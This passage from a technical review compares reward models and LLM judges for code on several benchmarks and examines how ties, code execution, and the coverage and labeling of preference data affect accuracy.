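| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 98.9 | 87.8 | 77.5 | 37.8 | 87.3 |
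| AceCodeRM-7B | Scalar | 96.2 | 84.2 | 65.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM | Generative | 96.3 | 81.8 | 56.6 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
| AceCodeRM-32B | Scalar | 97.9 | 76.2 | 43.2 | 64.9 | 73.7 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B | Generative, reasons first | 87.1 | 58.0 | 27.8 | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Generative | 84.2 | 36.2 | 11.6 | 40.5 | 39.1 |

Every judge does worse on the GitHub commits than on the contest code, so skill at judging short algorithmic puzzles evidently doesn't carry over well to ordinary software. The difference is negligible for Themis-RM-32B, the researchers' own model, but the other strong scalar models score between 10 and 15 points lower on the commits. AceMath-72B-RM, the mathematics model, has an even larger gap. It got 88.6% of the contest pairs right, about the same as CodeScaler-8B, which specializes in code, but only 58.1% of the commit pairs.

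Some of the drop may come from the labels, though. The wrong contest programs fail known tests, whereas the commit labels depend on whether the developers fixed a real fault and whether language models recognized it. The researchers also asked for task descriptions that were equally likely to lead a programmer to either version, so a judge may have to guess which behavior the developers wanted without seeing the rest of the project.

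Themis-RM-32B had an advantage here because its training data included many commit pairs collected in the same way from other projects. Its score of 93.2% shows that a scalar model can learn to predict which version came later. It is less certain that the model does this by finding faults, since repaired code may tend to contain more checks for unusual inputs, which a model could learn to look for instead.

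The partial-correctness scores need even more caution because they are based on only 37 pairs. A judge that guessed would usually get between 13 and 24 pairs right, so Skywork's 14 and Nemotron's 21 are both compatible with guessing, while Themis-RM-32B's 33 is not. But an older model, UltraRM-13B, got only six pairs right, far fewer than guessing would produce, which suggests that the wrong programs have some superficial quality that certain models score highly. A model that penalizes this quality could do well without finding any errors. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024, which scored only 56.7% across all the correctness pairs, got 29 of the 37 right, as many as Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM.

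Most existing reward models did much worse on the other four criteria. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored the faster program higher in only 64.6% of the speed pairs.

### What specialized training adds

CodeScaler-8B specializes in code, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is a general reward model of the same size. Their scores differ by only eight pairs out of 4,778, so CodeScaler-8B has no meaningful lead on ordinary correctness pairs.

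Reward models trained on code did better than general ones on programs altered to mislead a judge. Paul and colleagues took pairs of these programs from *Aletheia* (2026), a study of models trained to verify code. On the Python pairs, CodeScaler-8B scored 75.4% and the Skywork model 57.7%, and the gaps in C++ and Java were about as large. Themis-RM-32B scored 83.0%, while the general Nemotron model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 55.9%. Training on code seems to have made the specialists less dependent on features of a program other than its logic.

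*CodeScaler* (2026), the paper that introduced the model, reports a similar accuracy on ordinary pairs. The researchers randomly paired correct and incorrect programs that another model had written during training, and the reward model scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. If some pairs mixed answers to different problems, the reward model could also have raised this figure by giving higher scores to programs for easy problems, which are more often correct.

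A reward model trained specifically for programming can also perform worse than a general-purpose one. AceCodeRM-32B, trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs, scored almost 14 points below the much smaller Skywork model on correctness. It also scored below the 7-billion-parameter version of AceCodeRM.

### CodeJudgeBench

The generative judges score lowest on Themis-CodeRewardBench, but the published comparison includes none of the leading commercial reasoning models. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested some of these in *CodeJudgeBench*. They took 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025 and had strong models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt each one several times. As in JudgeBench, each pair contains one correct and one incorrect attempt, as determined by the problem's tests.

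The benchmark has 5,352 pairs in three tasks. In code generation, the judge picks the correct one of two solutions to a problem. In code repair, it also gets a faulty program with its error message and picks the repair that works. In test generation, it gets two test cases, each an input with an expected output, and picks the one whose expected output is correct.

A prompted judge sees every pair in both orders and can't declare a tie, and its score is its average accuracy over the two orders. Guessing therefore scores 50% for every kind of judge, which makes the comparison with scalar models fairer than on JudgeBench. General models also use the JudgeBench prompt, which has them write their own solution before judging.

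| Judge | Kind | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 79.1 | 83.3 | 77.3 |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reasoning | 72.4 | 73.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.0 |
| RM-R1-32B | Trained reasoning judge | 65.8 | 63.9 | 58.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary assistant | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 |
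| AceCodeRM-32B | Scalar | 57.8 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| AceCodeRM-7B | Scalar | 54.0 | 45.6 | 59.2 |

The newest judges in this table date from mid-2025 and have successors. Within that generation, long reasoning made a large difference. In code generation, Qwen3-8B beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 13 points and the scalar AceCodeRM-32B, which has four times as many parameters, by about the same amount. The task has 2,103 pairs, so chance can't explain gaps this large.

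RM-R1-32B, a reasoning model trained specifically as a judge, scored below the general reasoning models of similar size. Jiang and colleagues suspect that its training data for judging contained too little code.

The benchmark also has easy, medium and hard subsets, which Jiang and colleagues defined by how many of the best judges got each pair right. On the hard code-generation pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.2%, QwQ-32B 49.3% and AceCodeRM-32B 49.2%. The reasoning models' low scores are partly a result of how the subset was defined, because pairs were classed as hard when strong reasoning judges got them wrong. The scores therefore do not by themselves show that reasoning stops helping on hard problems.

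### Ties between separately scored programs

The generative judges in the Themis comparison had to score each program separately. Paul and colleagues say that the scores such judges write as text often have "low resolution", which leads to ties. A scalar model almost never gives two programs the same score, so even when it can't detect the error, it scores one program higher, and half the time that will be the correct one.

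To measure the effect directly, Jiang and colleagues had ten reasoning models score programs from the code-generation task one at a time, from 1 to 5, and then compared the scores within each pair. The table shows the results for five of the models. In the half-credit column, each tie counts as half a correct verdict.

| Judge | Correct program higher | Wrong program higher | Tied | With half credit for ties | Both programs shown together |
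|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 7.3 | 46.6 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5 | 7.6 | 46.9 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 9.7 | 51.6 | 64.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 11.4 | 49.2 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 44.8 | 67.0 |

When Qwen3-14B gave the two programs different scores, it ranked them correctly 86% of the time, but its overall accuracy falls below 50% if ties earn no credit. Half credit for ties removes most of the accuracy gap between its separate scores and its side-by-side verdicts, leaving 3.5 points. Almost 11 points remain for Qwen3-32B, so seeing both programs together can help beyond breaking ties. One likely reason is that a judge can focus on the places where the programs differ. In the earlier example, a judge that sees both versions will notice at once that only the starting values differ.

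The same effect probably explains the strangest numbers in the Themis table. LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B preferred the correct version in only 11.6% of the commit pairs. Most likely, it gave both versions the same score in most pairs and the benchmark counted ties as failures. It is much less likely that it preferred the wrong version in all the other pairs, because reversing its verdicts would then give 88.4% accuracy.

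If ties were counted as misses, they can explain part of R3-Qwen3-14B's deficit against the Skywork model, but not all of it. R3 missed 43.2% of the correctness pairs. Even if every miss was a tie, half credit would raise its score only from 56.8% to 78.4%, still well below Skywork's 87.3%. If Qwen3-Nemotron-32B-GenRM ranked no pair the wrong way round, half credit would raise its score from 79.3% to 89.7%, so ties might account for its whole deficit against Skywork.

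Newer models still struggle to judge near-identical code one piece at a time. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, on pairs of functions in which only one has a security flaw. The models had to say whether each function was vulnerable. Depending on the model and the benchmark, they got both functions right in only 6% to 25% of pairs. Flipping a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right, and giving every function the same answer would get none right.

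These low percentages therefore don't mean that the models learned nothing from the code. On a corrected score, where random flagging should earn zero, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 tied for first at 0.114. The small Qwen3-8B scored 0.090, so the stronger models did only slightly better. The test measures security rather than functional correctness, but a yes-or-no verdict is the coarsest possible score and hides small differences like these.

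### Small judges and frontier models

The generative judges may also have scored low on Themis-CodeRewardBench because they were too weak. All were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, whereas o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are commercial reasoning models. Stronger models judge code better. On CodeJudgeBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Qwen3-14B by almost ten points at judging code generation.

Model strength seems to matter less than the scoring method. Qwen3-14B lost 27 points when Jiang and colleagues had it score each program separately and gave no credit for ties. R3's correctness score on the Themis pairs rises only from 50.5% with 4 billion parameters to 56.8% with 14 billion. If that trend continued, R3 would have to be enormously larger to match the best scalar models. A frontier reasoning model given both programs side by side would probably do far better than R3, but the Themis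 results don't include that test.

### Repaired programs and independent attempts

The benchmarks also differ in where their wrong programs come from. In the Themis correctness pairs, one program is usually an edited version of the other. The pair may be a contestant's faulty submission and its repair, or a file before and after a developer changed it. In JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench, a strong language model wrote two complete solutions, and one of them failed a test. The two solutions can use different methods throughout, so a judge can't just look for the line that changed.

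AceCodeRM, which appears in both comparisons, shows how much this may matter. The 7-billion-parameter version got 84.2% of the contest pairs right on the Themis benchmark but only 54.0% on CodeJudgeBench, barely above chance. Both figures are for contest-style problems, so the subject matter alone can't explain the drop. But CodeJudgeBench uses newer problems and programs written by much stronger models, and either difference could also make its pairs harder to judge.

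A scalar model may be able to detect a faulty line because it looks unusual. But comparing two plausible solutions that use different methods requires tracing both, which favors a judge that can write out its working. This would explain why the scalar models did well on repairs and the reasoning models did well on independent attempts.

The evidence for this explanation is incomplete because AceCodeRM is the only scalar model in the CodeJudgeBench comparison, and it isn't among the best. The strongest Skywork-V2 model correctly judged 36 of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, which also consist of independent attempts, so newer scalar models can do much better than chance on such pairs. The 24-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and AceCodeRM-32B is probably larger than the general difference between reasoning and scalar models.

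Overall JudgeBench results also suggest that Themis scores don't transfer directly to other kinds of pairs. Paul and colleagues report 71.7% for Themis-RM-32B and 73.5% for Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, even though the Nemotron model trails by more than five points on the Themis correctness pairs. These totals cover all four JudgeBench subjects, so they are limited evidence about code specifically, but they don't show Themis-RM-32B's large lead carrying over.

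Reasoning models lead on JudgeBench's coding pairs, and CodeJudgeBench supports that result with about 50 times as many code-generation pairs. The Themis results don't overturn it, but they show that scalar models are good at recognizing repairs, while judges that score each program separately on a coarse scale are not.

### Comments, explanations and the order of programs

A program's comments, who wrote it and whether a judge reads it first can all affect the judge's verdict, even though none of them determines whether the program works.

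Jiang and colleagues gave 12 judges the same programs with and without comments. Average accuracy was 70.3% with comments and 69.3% without them. It was 71.4% when the judges saw the complete reply, including any explanation around the code. The one-point loss from removing comments is small, though Jiang and colleagues call it significant. Some judges showed larger differences. On programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, RM-R1-32B gained about six points from seeing the complete reply, while Gemini 2.5 Pro itself lost about three.

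An explanation of what a program is supposed to do can help a judge check whether the program does it. An explanation can also persuade a judge that faulty code is correct, and the averages don't separate these two effects.

The model that wrote the program had a larger effect on the judges' accuracy. When shown the code and comments but no explanation, the 12 judges averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose programs were the hardest to judge, was also the best judge in the study. This fits a pattern from JudgeBench, where stronger models' errors seemed harder to find. As models improve, their mistakes will probably become harder for a judge of fixed skill to catch.

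Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 percentage points. RM-R1-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better when the correct program came second, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that code judges' verdicts vary with the model, task format and prompt wording.

A correct verdict doesn't prove that the judge found the error. Wang and colleagues compared judges' reasons with those of human experts on examples from general conversation, science, several languages and code. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons agreed with the experts' almost 50% less. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' points. In one example, o3-mini praised an advertisement for stating that it kept to a length limit, while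 o3 checked the length.

A judge could similarly rely on a code comment such as "handles negative values" without testing the program on negative values. It could then judge many pairs correctly but still fail on programs whose comments are wrong.

### Showing the judge what happens when the program runs

Running the code is the surest way to avoid such mistakes. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested how much judges gain from seeing the result in *BigCodeArena*. They built a website where people asked for programs, received answers from two anonymous models, ran both and voted. Over five months they collected more than 14,000 conversations. They kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two turns and in which someone had run the code.

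The votes form a benchmark called BigCodeReward. A judge sees the requests and the final answers and predicts which answer the person preferred, if either. Zhuo and colleagues ran each judge twice, once with only the text and once with the code's output as well, which could be printed text, a plot or a screenshot of a web page.

| Judge | All tasks, text only | All tasks, with output | Problem solving, text only | Problem solving, with output |
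|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | 52.2 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.3 | 64.5 | 56.5 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | 43.8 | 57.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 57.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 |

Random choice among the three possible verdicts would score about 33%. The output improved the overall scores of 13 of the 15 judges. The two exceptions were versions of InternVL3. The larger one lost 17 points on web design, where a judge has to interpret screenshots, but gained four points on problem solving, so it may have been bad at using images.

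Problem solving, which covers logic and algorithms, is the category closest to functional correctness. Zhuo and colleagues describe the gains from seeing the output as smaller here than for diagrams and games. But their published scores, averaged over all 15 judges, show a gain of 6.5 points for problem solving, the second largest after diagrams (10.2) and well above games (2.9). Seeing the output therefore seems to help with algorithms as well as with the appearance of a page.

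BigCodeReward's scores measure agreement with people's preferences, not correctness. The voters had seen the programs run, so showing a judge the same output would bring its choices closer to theirs even if the voters cared mainly about colors and layout. All the judges were generative, because few scalar models can process images, so the results can't be used to compare generative models with scalar ones.

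### A judge that runs its own tests

In BigCodeReward, the judge receives whatever output the website produced. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a judge called TIR-Judge to choose what to run. It writes some reasoning, then a short Python program, reads the result and continues, with up to three runs before its verdict. In one example, a poem had to contain at least 350 words. A text-only judge claimed that the poem had 392 and approved it. TIR-Judge counted the words with a line of Python, got 321 and rejected the poem.

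The judges were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, further trained on about 26,000 sets of answers with known preferences. A correct verdict earned the full reward of 1 only if the judge also followed the required format and its code ran without errors. A correct verdict that failed either condition earned 0.1, and a wrong verdict earned 0. For safety and general chat, the format rule also prohibited code, to discourage unnecessary runs.

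One version was first trained to imitate about 10,000 successful judgments from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another was trained repeatedly on its own successful judgments, without a teacher model. At 4 billion parameters, the version without a teacher did 1.2% better.

On seven benchmarks, Xu and colleagues report gains of up to 6.4% over strong text-only reasoning judges when the judge scores answers separately, and up to 7.7% when it compares two. Only one of the benchmarks, CodeJudgeBench, is entirely about code, so these figures don't measure how much running code helps when the answers are programs.

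Running code should help a judge find inputs on which programs disagree, such as the two from the start of this section. If the judge ran both on 20 random lists of three numbers, it would have a 93% chance of finding at least one disagreement, since one such list in eight is entirely negative. It would no longer need to trace the code, but it would still have to decide whether the right answer for −3, −1, −2 is 0 or −1.

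The test-generation task in CodeJudgeBench measures how well a judge can tell which expected output is right. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% on it and Qwen3-8B only 54.0%. A weak judge that can run programs may therefore find an input on which two programs give different outputs and still choose the wrong program.

Many programs a judge might see also cannot be run. Paul and colleagues point out that self-contained code, which needs no other files or libraries, is very rare outside contests and exercises. A judge given a single file from a large project, like those in the GitHub pairs, may have only the text to evaluate.

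## Which tasks the preference data cover

A scalar reward model can't run a program or write out a trace of its execution. Its score depends on what its base model had already learned and on the comparisons in its preference data. The coverage of that data is the range of tasks, languages and kinds of error it includes, and its composition is the share of records for each.

A preference dataset can include many examples of a task and still miss the errors that matter. Suppose a developer collects a million pairs of Python programs, and in every pair the chosen program runs correctly and the rejected one crashes. None of these programs runs but returns the wrong number, so training doesn't teach the reward model to score such a program lower.

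### Differences that never occur in training

The Bradley–Terry loss makes this precise. Take a toy reward model that scores a program on only two features, a tidy layout and a correct loop limit:

r = a × layout + b × limit

Each feature is 1 if the program has it and 0 if not, and training adjusts the weights a and b. The loss depends only on the gap between two scores. If both programs in every pair have a correct loop limit, b, the weight on that feature, cancels out of the gap. Training then never changes b, and the model still scores loop limits with b's initial value.

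A different problem arises if the chosen program always has both features and the rejected one has neither. The gap is then a + b, so training can determine the sum but not a and b separately. Weights of a = 2 and b = 0 give the same loss as a = 0 and b = 2. But a tidy program with the wrong limit scores two points above a messy one with the right limit under the first weights, and two points below it under the second.

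Real reward models have far more weights and build their features from what the base model learned, so training on one kind of difference also changes how they score others, but the ambiguity remains. Liu and colleagues at Skywork criticize current preference data for supplying two responses while ignoring the difference between them, which leaves it unclear what a reward model learns. When they mixed pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, their reward models tended to learn spurious patterns such as text format, an observation they describe as under-studied.

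The mix of tasks matters because every record counts equally in the average loss. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 70% of advice pairs and the shorter one in 70% of coding pairs, and advice makes up 90% of the data. Raters then choose the longer answer in 66% of all pairs. A reward model that couldn't distinguish the two tasks would learn to favor length everywhere, including in code. If it could distinguish them, it could learn both preferences, and coding's small share would do little harm as long as there were enough coding pairs.

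### Did shared data make the 2024 models alike?

The five 2024 reward models all scored between 59% and 64% on JudgeBench. Tan and colleagues suggest this is probably because the models shared training data, such as HelpSteer2 and Skywork's collection of 80,000 pairs. Models trained on the same data would have the same gaps, which would fit the four identical scores of 50% in coding.

Liu and colleagues found a similar lack of variety on RewardBench, where 16 of the top 20 models used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had highly similar training data. The count doesn't separate these two possible causes, so it can't show how much of the similarity came from the data.

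Shared open datasets can't easily explain why two of the five JudgeBench models resembled the Skywork models in coding. Both are from the InternLM2 series and also scored exactly 50%, but Liu and colleagues report that the series' developers used 2.4 million closed-source pairs in English and Chinese. The closed collection may have had the same gaps as the open ones, perhaps because both contained few contest programs with subtle errors, but outsiders can't check this.

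The overall scores were about as close as we would expect from equally good models. On 350 pairs, chance alone would spread such models' scores by about 2.6 points (one standard deviation), and the actual spread was 2.3 points. Shared data may be one reason the models were about equally good, but the close scores aren't strong evidence for that.

Developers have kept reusing the same data. To train a generative reward model, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, collected about 109,000 pairs from Skywork's 2024 collection, HelpSteer3, a set of mathematics pairs and a set of code pairs. After filtering, they trained on about 55,000.

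### Task shares and gains in the Skywork models

Skywork's second generation of reward models used a much larger collection, SynPref-40M. Liu and colleagues gathered its 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and selected 26 million of them to train the regular models. Over 95% of the pairs are in English, and over 99% have a prompt, answers or both written by a language model.

Language models also sorted the prompts into task categories, and human checkers agreed with 96.2% of the labels in a sample of 500. Requests for information made up 40.4% of the data, and coding and debugging made up 32.7%. The rest was advice (10.9%), mathematics (7.5%), creative writing (4.1%), reasoning (2.2%) and other tasks (about 2%).

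The table lists four of these shares alongside the JudgeBench scores of the 2024 and 2025 Skywork models, both built on Llama-3.1-8B. The 2025 model is the regular version, trained on 26 million pairs. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores.

| Task in SynPref-40M | Share | JudgeBench category | 2024 model | 2025 model | Gain in points | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
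| Information seeking | 40.4% | Knowledge | 59.1 | 76.6 | 17.5 | 43% |
| Coding and debugging | 32.7% | Coding | 50.0 | 78.6 | 28.6 | 57% |
| Mathematics | 7.5% | Math | 76.8 | 89.3 | 12.5 | 54% |
| Reasoning | 2.2% | Reasoning | 64.3 | 75.5 | 11.2 | 31% |

The two best-covered tasks gained the most points, as we would expect if coverage mattered, but a comparison of four tasks can't show cause. Even if gains were unrelated to coverage, the two largest would fall in the two best-covered tasks one time in six.

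The gains are also imprecise. The coding gain is 12 pairs out of 42, with a standard error of about 10 points, so its lead over the knowledge gain could easily be due to chance. The pattern weakens further if we compare the proportional drop in errors instead of the gain in points, because a model that starts at 77% has less room to improve than one that starts at 50%. In mathematics, errors fell from 13 to 6, a larger proportional drop than in knowledge, although mathematics had less than a fifth of knowledge's share of the preference data.

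Reasoning is a small share of the full collection, but if the 26 million training pairs have the same composition, it accounts for about 570,000 of them, seven times as many pairs as the whole 2024 dataset. Even the least-covered of the four tasks would then have had far more data than before. The labeling method also changed, so the gains in the table can't be attributed to coverage alone. A better test would compare the number of pairs for each task before and after, with the same labeling method.

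The preference data's category names also don't match JudgeBench's exactly. JudgeBench's knowledge pairs are exam questions, while people seeking information may ask about anything from a film's plot to a drug's side effects. Its coding pairs are contest problems, but "coding and debugging" could just as well mean help with setting up a library. That label also doesn't specify how the programs in the data differ, such as in correctness or speed. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that Skywork trained on the same collection was far worse at picking the faster of two programs than at picking the correct one.

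The Llama reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs trailed o3-mini (high) most in coding, by 21.4 points, although coding was one of the best-covered tasks in its data. It trailed by 14.3 points in reasoning, but judged one more test pair correctly in mathematics, which made up only 7.5% of the data. The reasoning model may have done better in coding because it writes out its working, but the reward model's coding data may also have covered the wrong kinds of error.

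### Collecting comparisons of code

Controlled experiments that change the coverage but keep the training method the same are better evidence. Paul and colleagues ran several while developing the Themis reward models. Their training set, Themis-CodePreference, has more than 350,000 pairs of programs and covers the same eight languages and five qualities as their benchmark.

Some of the pairs come from GitHub commits, found in the same way as those in the benchmark. Most commits don't clearly improve any of the five qualities, so the main difficulty is finding those that do. The researchers used language models to generate search terms for each quality, then trained small classifiers on the commits these terms turned up and used the classifiers to find more commits of the same kind. To filter out careless work, they used only projects with at least 15 stars (users' bookmarks), five contributors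 and ten reported issues. They also left out changes that the project later reversed.

The training commits date from before March 2019 and the benchmark commits from June 2019 or later, and the two sets come from different projects. This makes it unlikely that a model was trained on the test pairs. But both sets contain only single-file changes, so neither covers errors that arise between files, such as when one file passes a value to a function in another file that expects a different unit.

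Programming contests supplied pairs of programs that differ in correctness, running time or memory use. For the other code pairs, the researchers took language models' answers to users' requests and inserted errors into some of them. Before training on this code, the reward models trained on about 110,000 general preference pairs, which teach broad notions such as relevance and helpfulness.

### Leaving out criteria and languages

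Paul and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter Themis model on pairs for one criterion at a time. The table gives its accuracy on each part of their benchmark.

| Code pairs used in training | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five criteria | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Correctness only | 90.3 | 58.8 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 75.6 |
| Speed only | 74.9 | 82.7 | 66.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 |
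| Memory use only | 70.0 | 67.8 | 83.7 | 56.3 | 68.7 |
| Readability only | 76.6 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 71.1 | 67.7 |
| Security only | 78.7 | 60.1 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 87.3 |

How well a model judged correctness depended mostly on whether it was trained on correctness pairs. A model trained only on these pairs came within two points of the full model, while models trained without them scored 13 to 22 points below it. But the model trained only on correctness pairs picked the faster program just 58.8% of the time, not far above chance. Its training data included a lot of code, but few of the pairs would have trained it to prefer faster programs.

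Each single-criterion set is smaller than the full collection, so some of the loss could come from having fewer pairs. But size can't explain the whole pattern, because in every column the best single-criterion model is the one trained on that column's criterion. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that coverage matters than the comparison of Skywork's shares with its gains.

The models still did better than chance on criteria they had no pairs for. A security fix often repairs a fault as well, so a model can learn something about correctness from security pairs. Paul and colleagues conclude that training on correctness transfers better to the other criteria than training on those criteria transfers to correctness, but their numbers don't support this. The correctness-only model averaged 66.7% on the four other criteria, while the four other models averaged 75.0% on correctness.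 Compared with the full model, the correctness-only model scored an average of 22 points lower on the other criteria, and the other models scored an average of 17 points lower on correctness.

Even the general preference pairs, which come from outside programming, helped the model judge code correctness. In a version trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, leaving them out lowered accuracy on that task from 89.4% to 86.4%.

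The researchers kept the number of pairs at 50,000 and changed only which programming languages the pairs came from. The scores below combine all five criteria, so they don't measure correctness alone.

| Languages in training | C | C++ | C# | Go | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 84.6 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 88.0 | 87.1 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| Java only | 80.3 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 82.1 | 81.4 |
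| Python only | 72.1 | 69.8 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 83.4 | 86.0 |

Using Python for all 50,000 pairs raised the Python score by only 0.8 points over the mixed set, a difference that could be due to chance, and lowered the C++ score by almost 14 points. With the total number of pairs fixed, including other languages lowered the Python score very little.

Training on one programming language carried over best to similar languages. Python, JavaScript and Ruby let a variable hold a number at one moment and text at the next. The Python-trained model judged JavaScript almost as well as the mixed model did, and it scored about five points higher on Ruby than the Java-trained model did. On C, C++ and C#, which like Java require the programmer to fix each variable's type in advance, the Java-trained model scored eight to ten points higher than the Python-trained one.

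The Python-trained model's scores vary considerably between languages, from 69.5% in C# to 86.0% in Python, although Paul and colleagues describe the differences as small for all the models in this experiment.

### Inserting bugs and removing clues

A developer who wants to cover a particular kind of error can create it. The usual method is to take a working program, have a language model insert one bug, and use the original as the chosen answer. Here is a function that should count the readings above a limit:

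```python
def count_above(readings, limit):
    """Count the readings that exceed the limit."""
    return sum(1 for r in readings if r > limit)
```

The altered version might look like this:

```python
def count_above(readings, limit):
    return sum(1 for r in readings if r >= limit)
```

The new version also counts readings exactly equal to the limit, which is a realistic mistake. But it no longer has the description under the function's name, and a reward model could learn to check for that description instead of comparing the logic. If 60% of the altered programs had lost their description and the originals had all kept theirs, a model that did this and guessed on the remaining pairs would get 80% of the training pairs right.

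Developers can remove such clues by deleting the comments and descriptions from both programs and formatting both with the same tool. They also need to run tests, because an inserted change may be harmless. For example, if no reading can equal the limit, the two versions above always give the same result, so the label is meaningless.

Clean pairs like these solve the problem of the two weights in the toy model, because the layout is the same in both answers and only the error can explain the label. Two independent attempts at a problem differ in dozens of ways, and you can't tell from one label which difference mattered.

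The disadvantage of having a language model insert bugs is that the data cover only the bugs it produces on request, which may differ from the mistakes models make when asked for correct code. Malik and colleagues found that reward models caught planted factual errors more easily than natural ones. The Themis training set also includes human mistakes from contests and software projects, which should reduce this risk. The Themis ablations vary the criteria and languages but not the origin of the errors, so they don't measure how much the inserted bugs contributed.

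Chen and colleagues labeled the stylistic differences instead of removing them. For each training pair, a large language model listed the differences between the two answers, quoted the relevant passages and marked each difference as material or immaterial. A material difference affects factual correctness, valid reasoning or an explicit requirement of the prompt. Length and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the prompt asks for them. The language model then wrote its criteria from this list without access to the answers, which kept it from writing criteria to justify a preference it had already formed.

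The 8-billion-parameter judge trained on these examples had the highest chat score in the published RM-Bench comparison, 73.1%. It scored 63.2% on code, behind four other judges. The judges differ in their base models and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it is easier to recognize that longer comments don't affect whether code is correct than to work out whether a changed loop limit makes it wrong.

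### Improved and damaged reasoning

In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to the reasoning that a model writes before its program. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct write its reasoning for problems drawn from a collection of 24,000 coding problems, then write an improved version and a damaged version of each piece of reasoning. The changes affected factual accuracy, logical completeness or the connections between steps. A damaged version might leave out the case of negative inputs.

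They formed pairs from these texts that prefer the improved version over the damaged one, the improved version over the original, and the original over the damaged one. Using all three kinds makes it harder for a reward model to rely on a simple clue. If the data only paired originals with damaged versions, the model could succeed by marking down rewritten text. That fails when an improved version is paired with the original, because the rewritten text is the better one.

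To test the resulting reward models, Fan and colleagues built a benchmark of 219 pairs of good and flawed reasoning. GPT-4o checked both the logic and whether the program followed it, and two of the researchers then reviewed the results independently. They couldn't judge the reasoning only by whether the program passed its tests, because a program based on sound reasoning can fail over a missing import, and one based on flawed reasoning can pass by luck.

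The table compares reward models trained on these pairs with models built from the same bases but trained on scores instead of comparisons. The last two columns come from RewardBench.

| Reward model | Reasoning pairs (219) | Code | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 50.3 | 52.8 | 60.0 |
| 3B, trained on scores | 51.0 | 49.4 | 47.2 |
| 3B, trained on pairs | 57.9 | 63.6 | 93.5 |
| 7B, before training | 53.8 | 43.9 | 65.8 |
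| 7B, trained on scores | 57.7 | 80.2 | 71.8 |
| 7B, trained on pairs | 62.6 | 88.6 | 99.8 |

Training on pairs worked better in all six comparisons. On the reasoning benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model's advantage was only about 11 pairs, which could be due to chance.

The mathematics score looks too high, because a small model trained only on coding problems got 99.8% of the pairs right, while DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, got 78.5%. Liu and colleagues note that RewardBench's creators acknowledge possible spurious correlations in its reasoning sections. The reward model may have learned to prefer carefully worded reasoning, which could be enough to pick the right answer in these pairs without checking the mathematics.

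The same model scored 88.6% on code, below the 92.8% scored by Eurus-RM-7B, an older reward model of the same size. On the reasoning pairs, it scored 62.6% and Eurus-RM-7B scored 57.0%. Its training pairs compared explanations of how to solve a problem, not finished programs, which may be why it was weaker at spotting bugs.

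## Label quality, amount of data and choice of base model

A preference dataset can include the kind of error a reward model needs to recognize and still label the wrong program as better. Developers who add a few million pairs to cover more tasks often also change how they label the data, and may switch to a newer base model. If the reward model then judges correctness better, the cause could be the labels, the amount of data or the base model rather than the wider coverage. Some experiments change only one of these factors at a time.

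### What a wrong label costs

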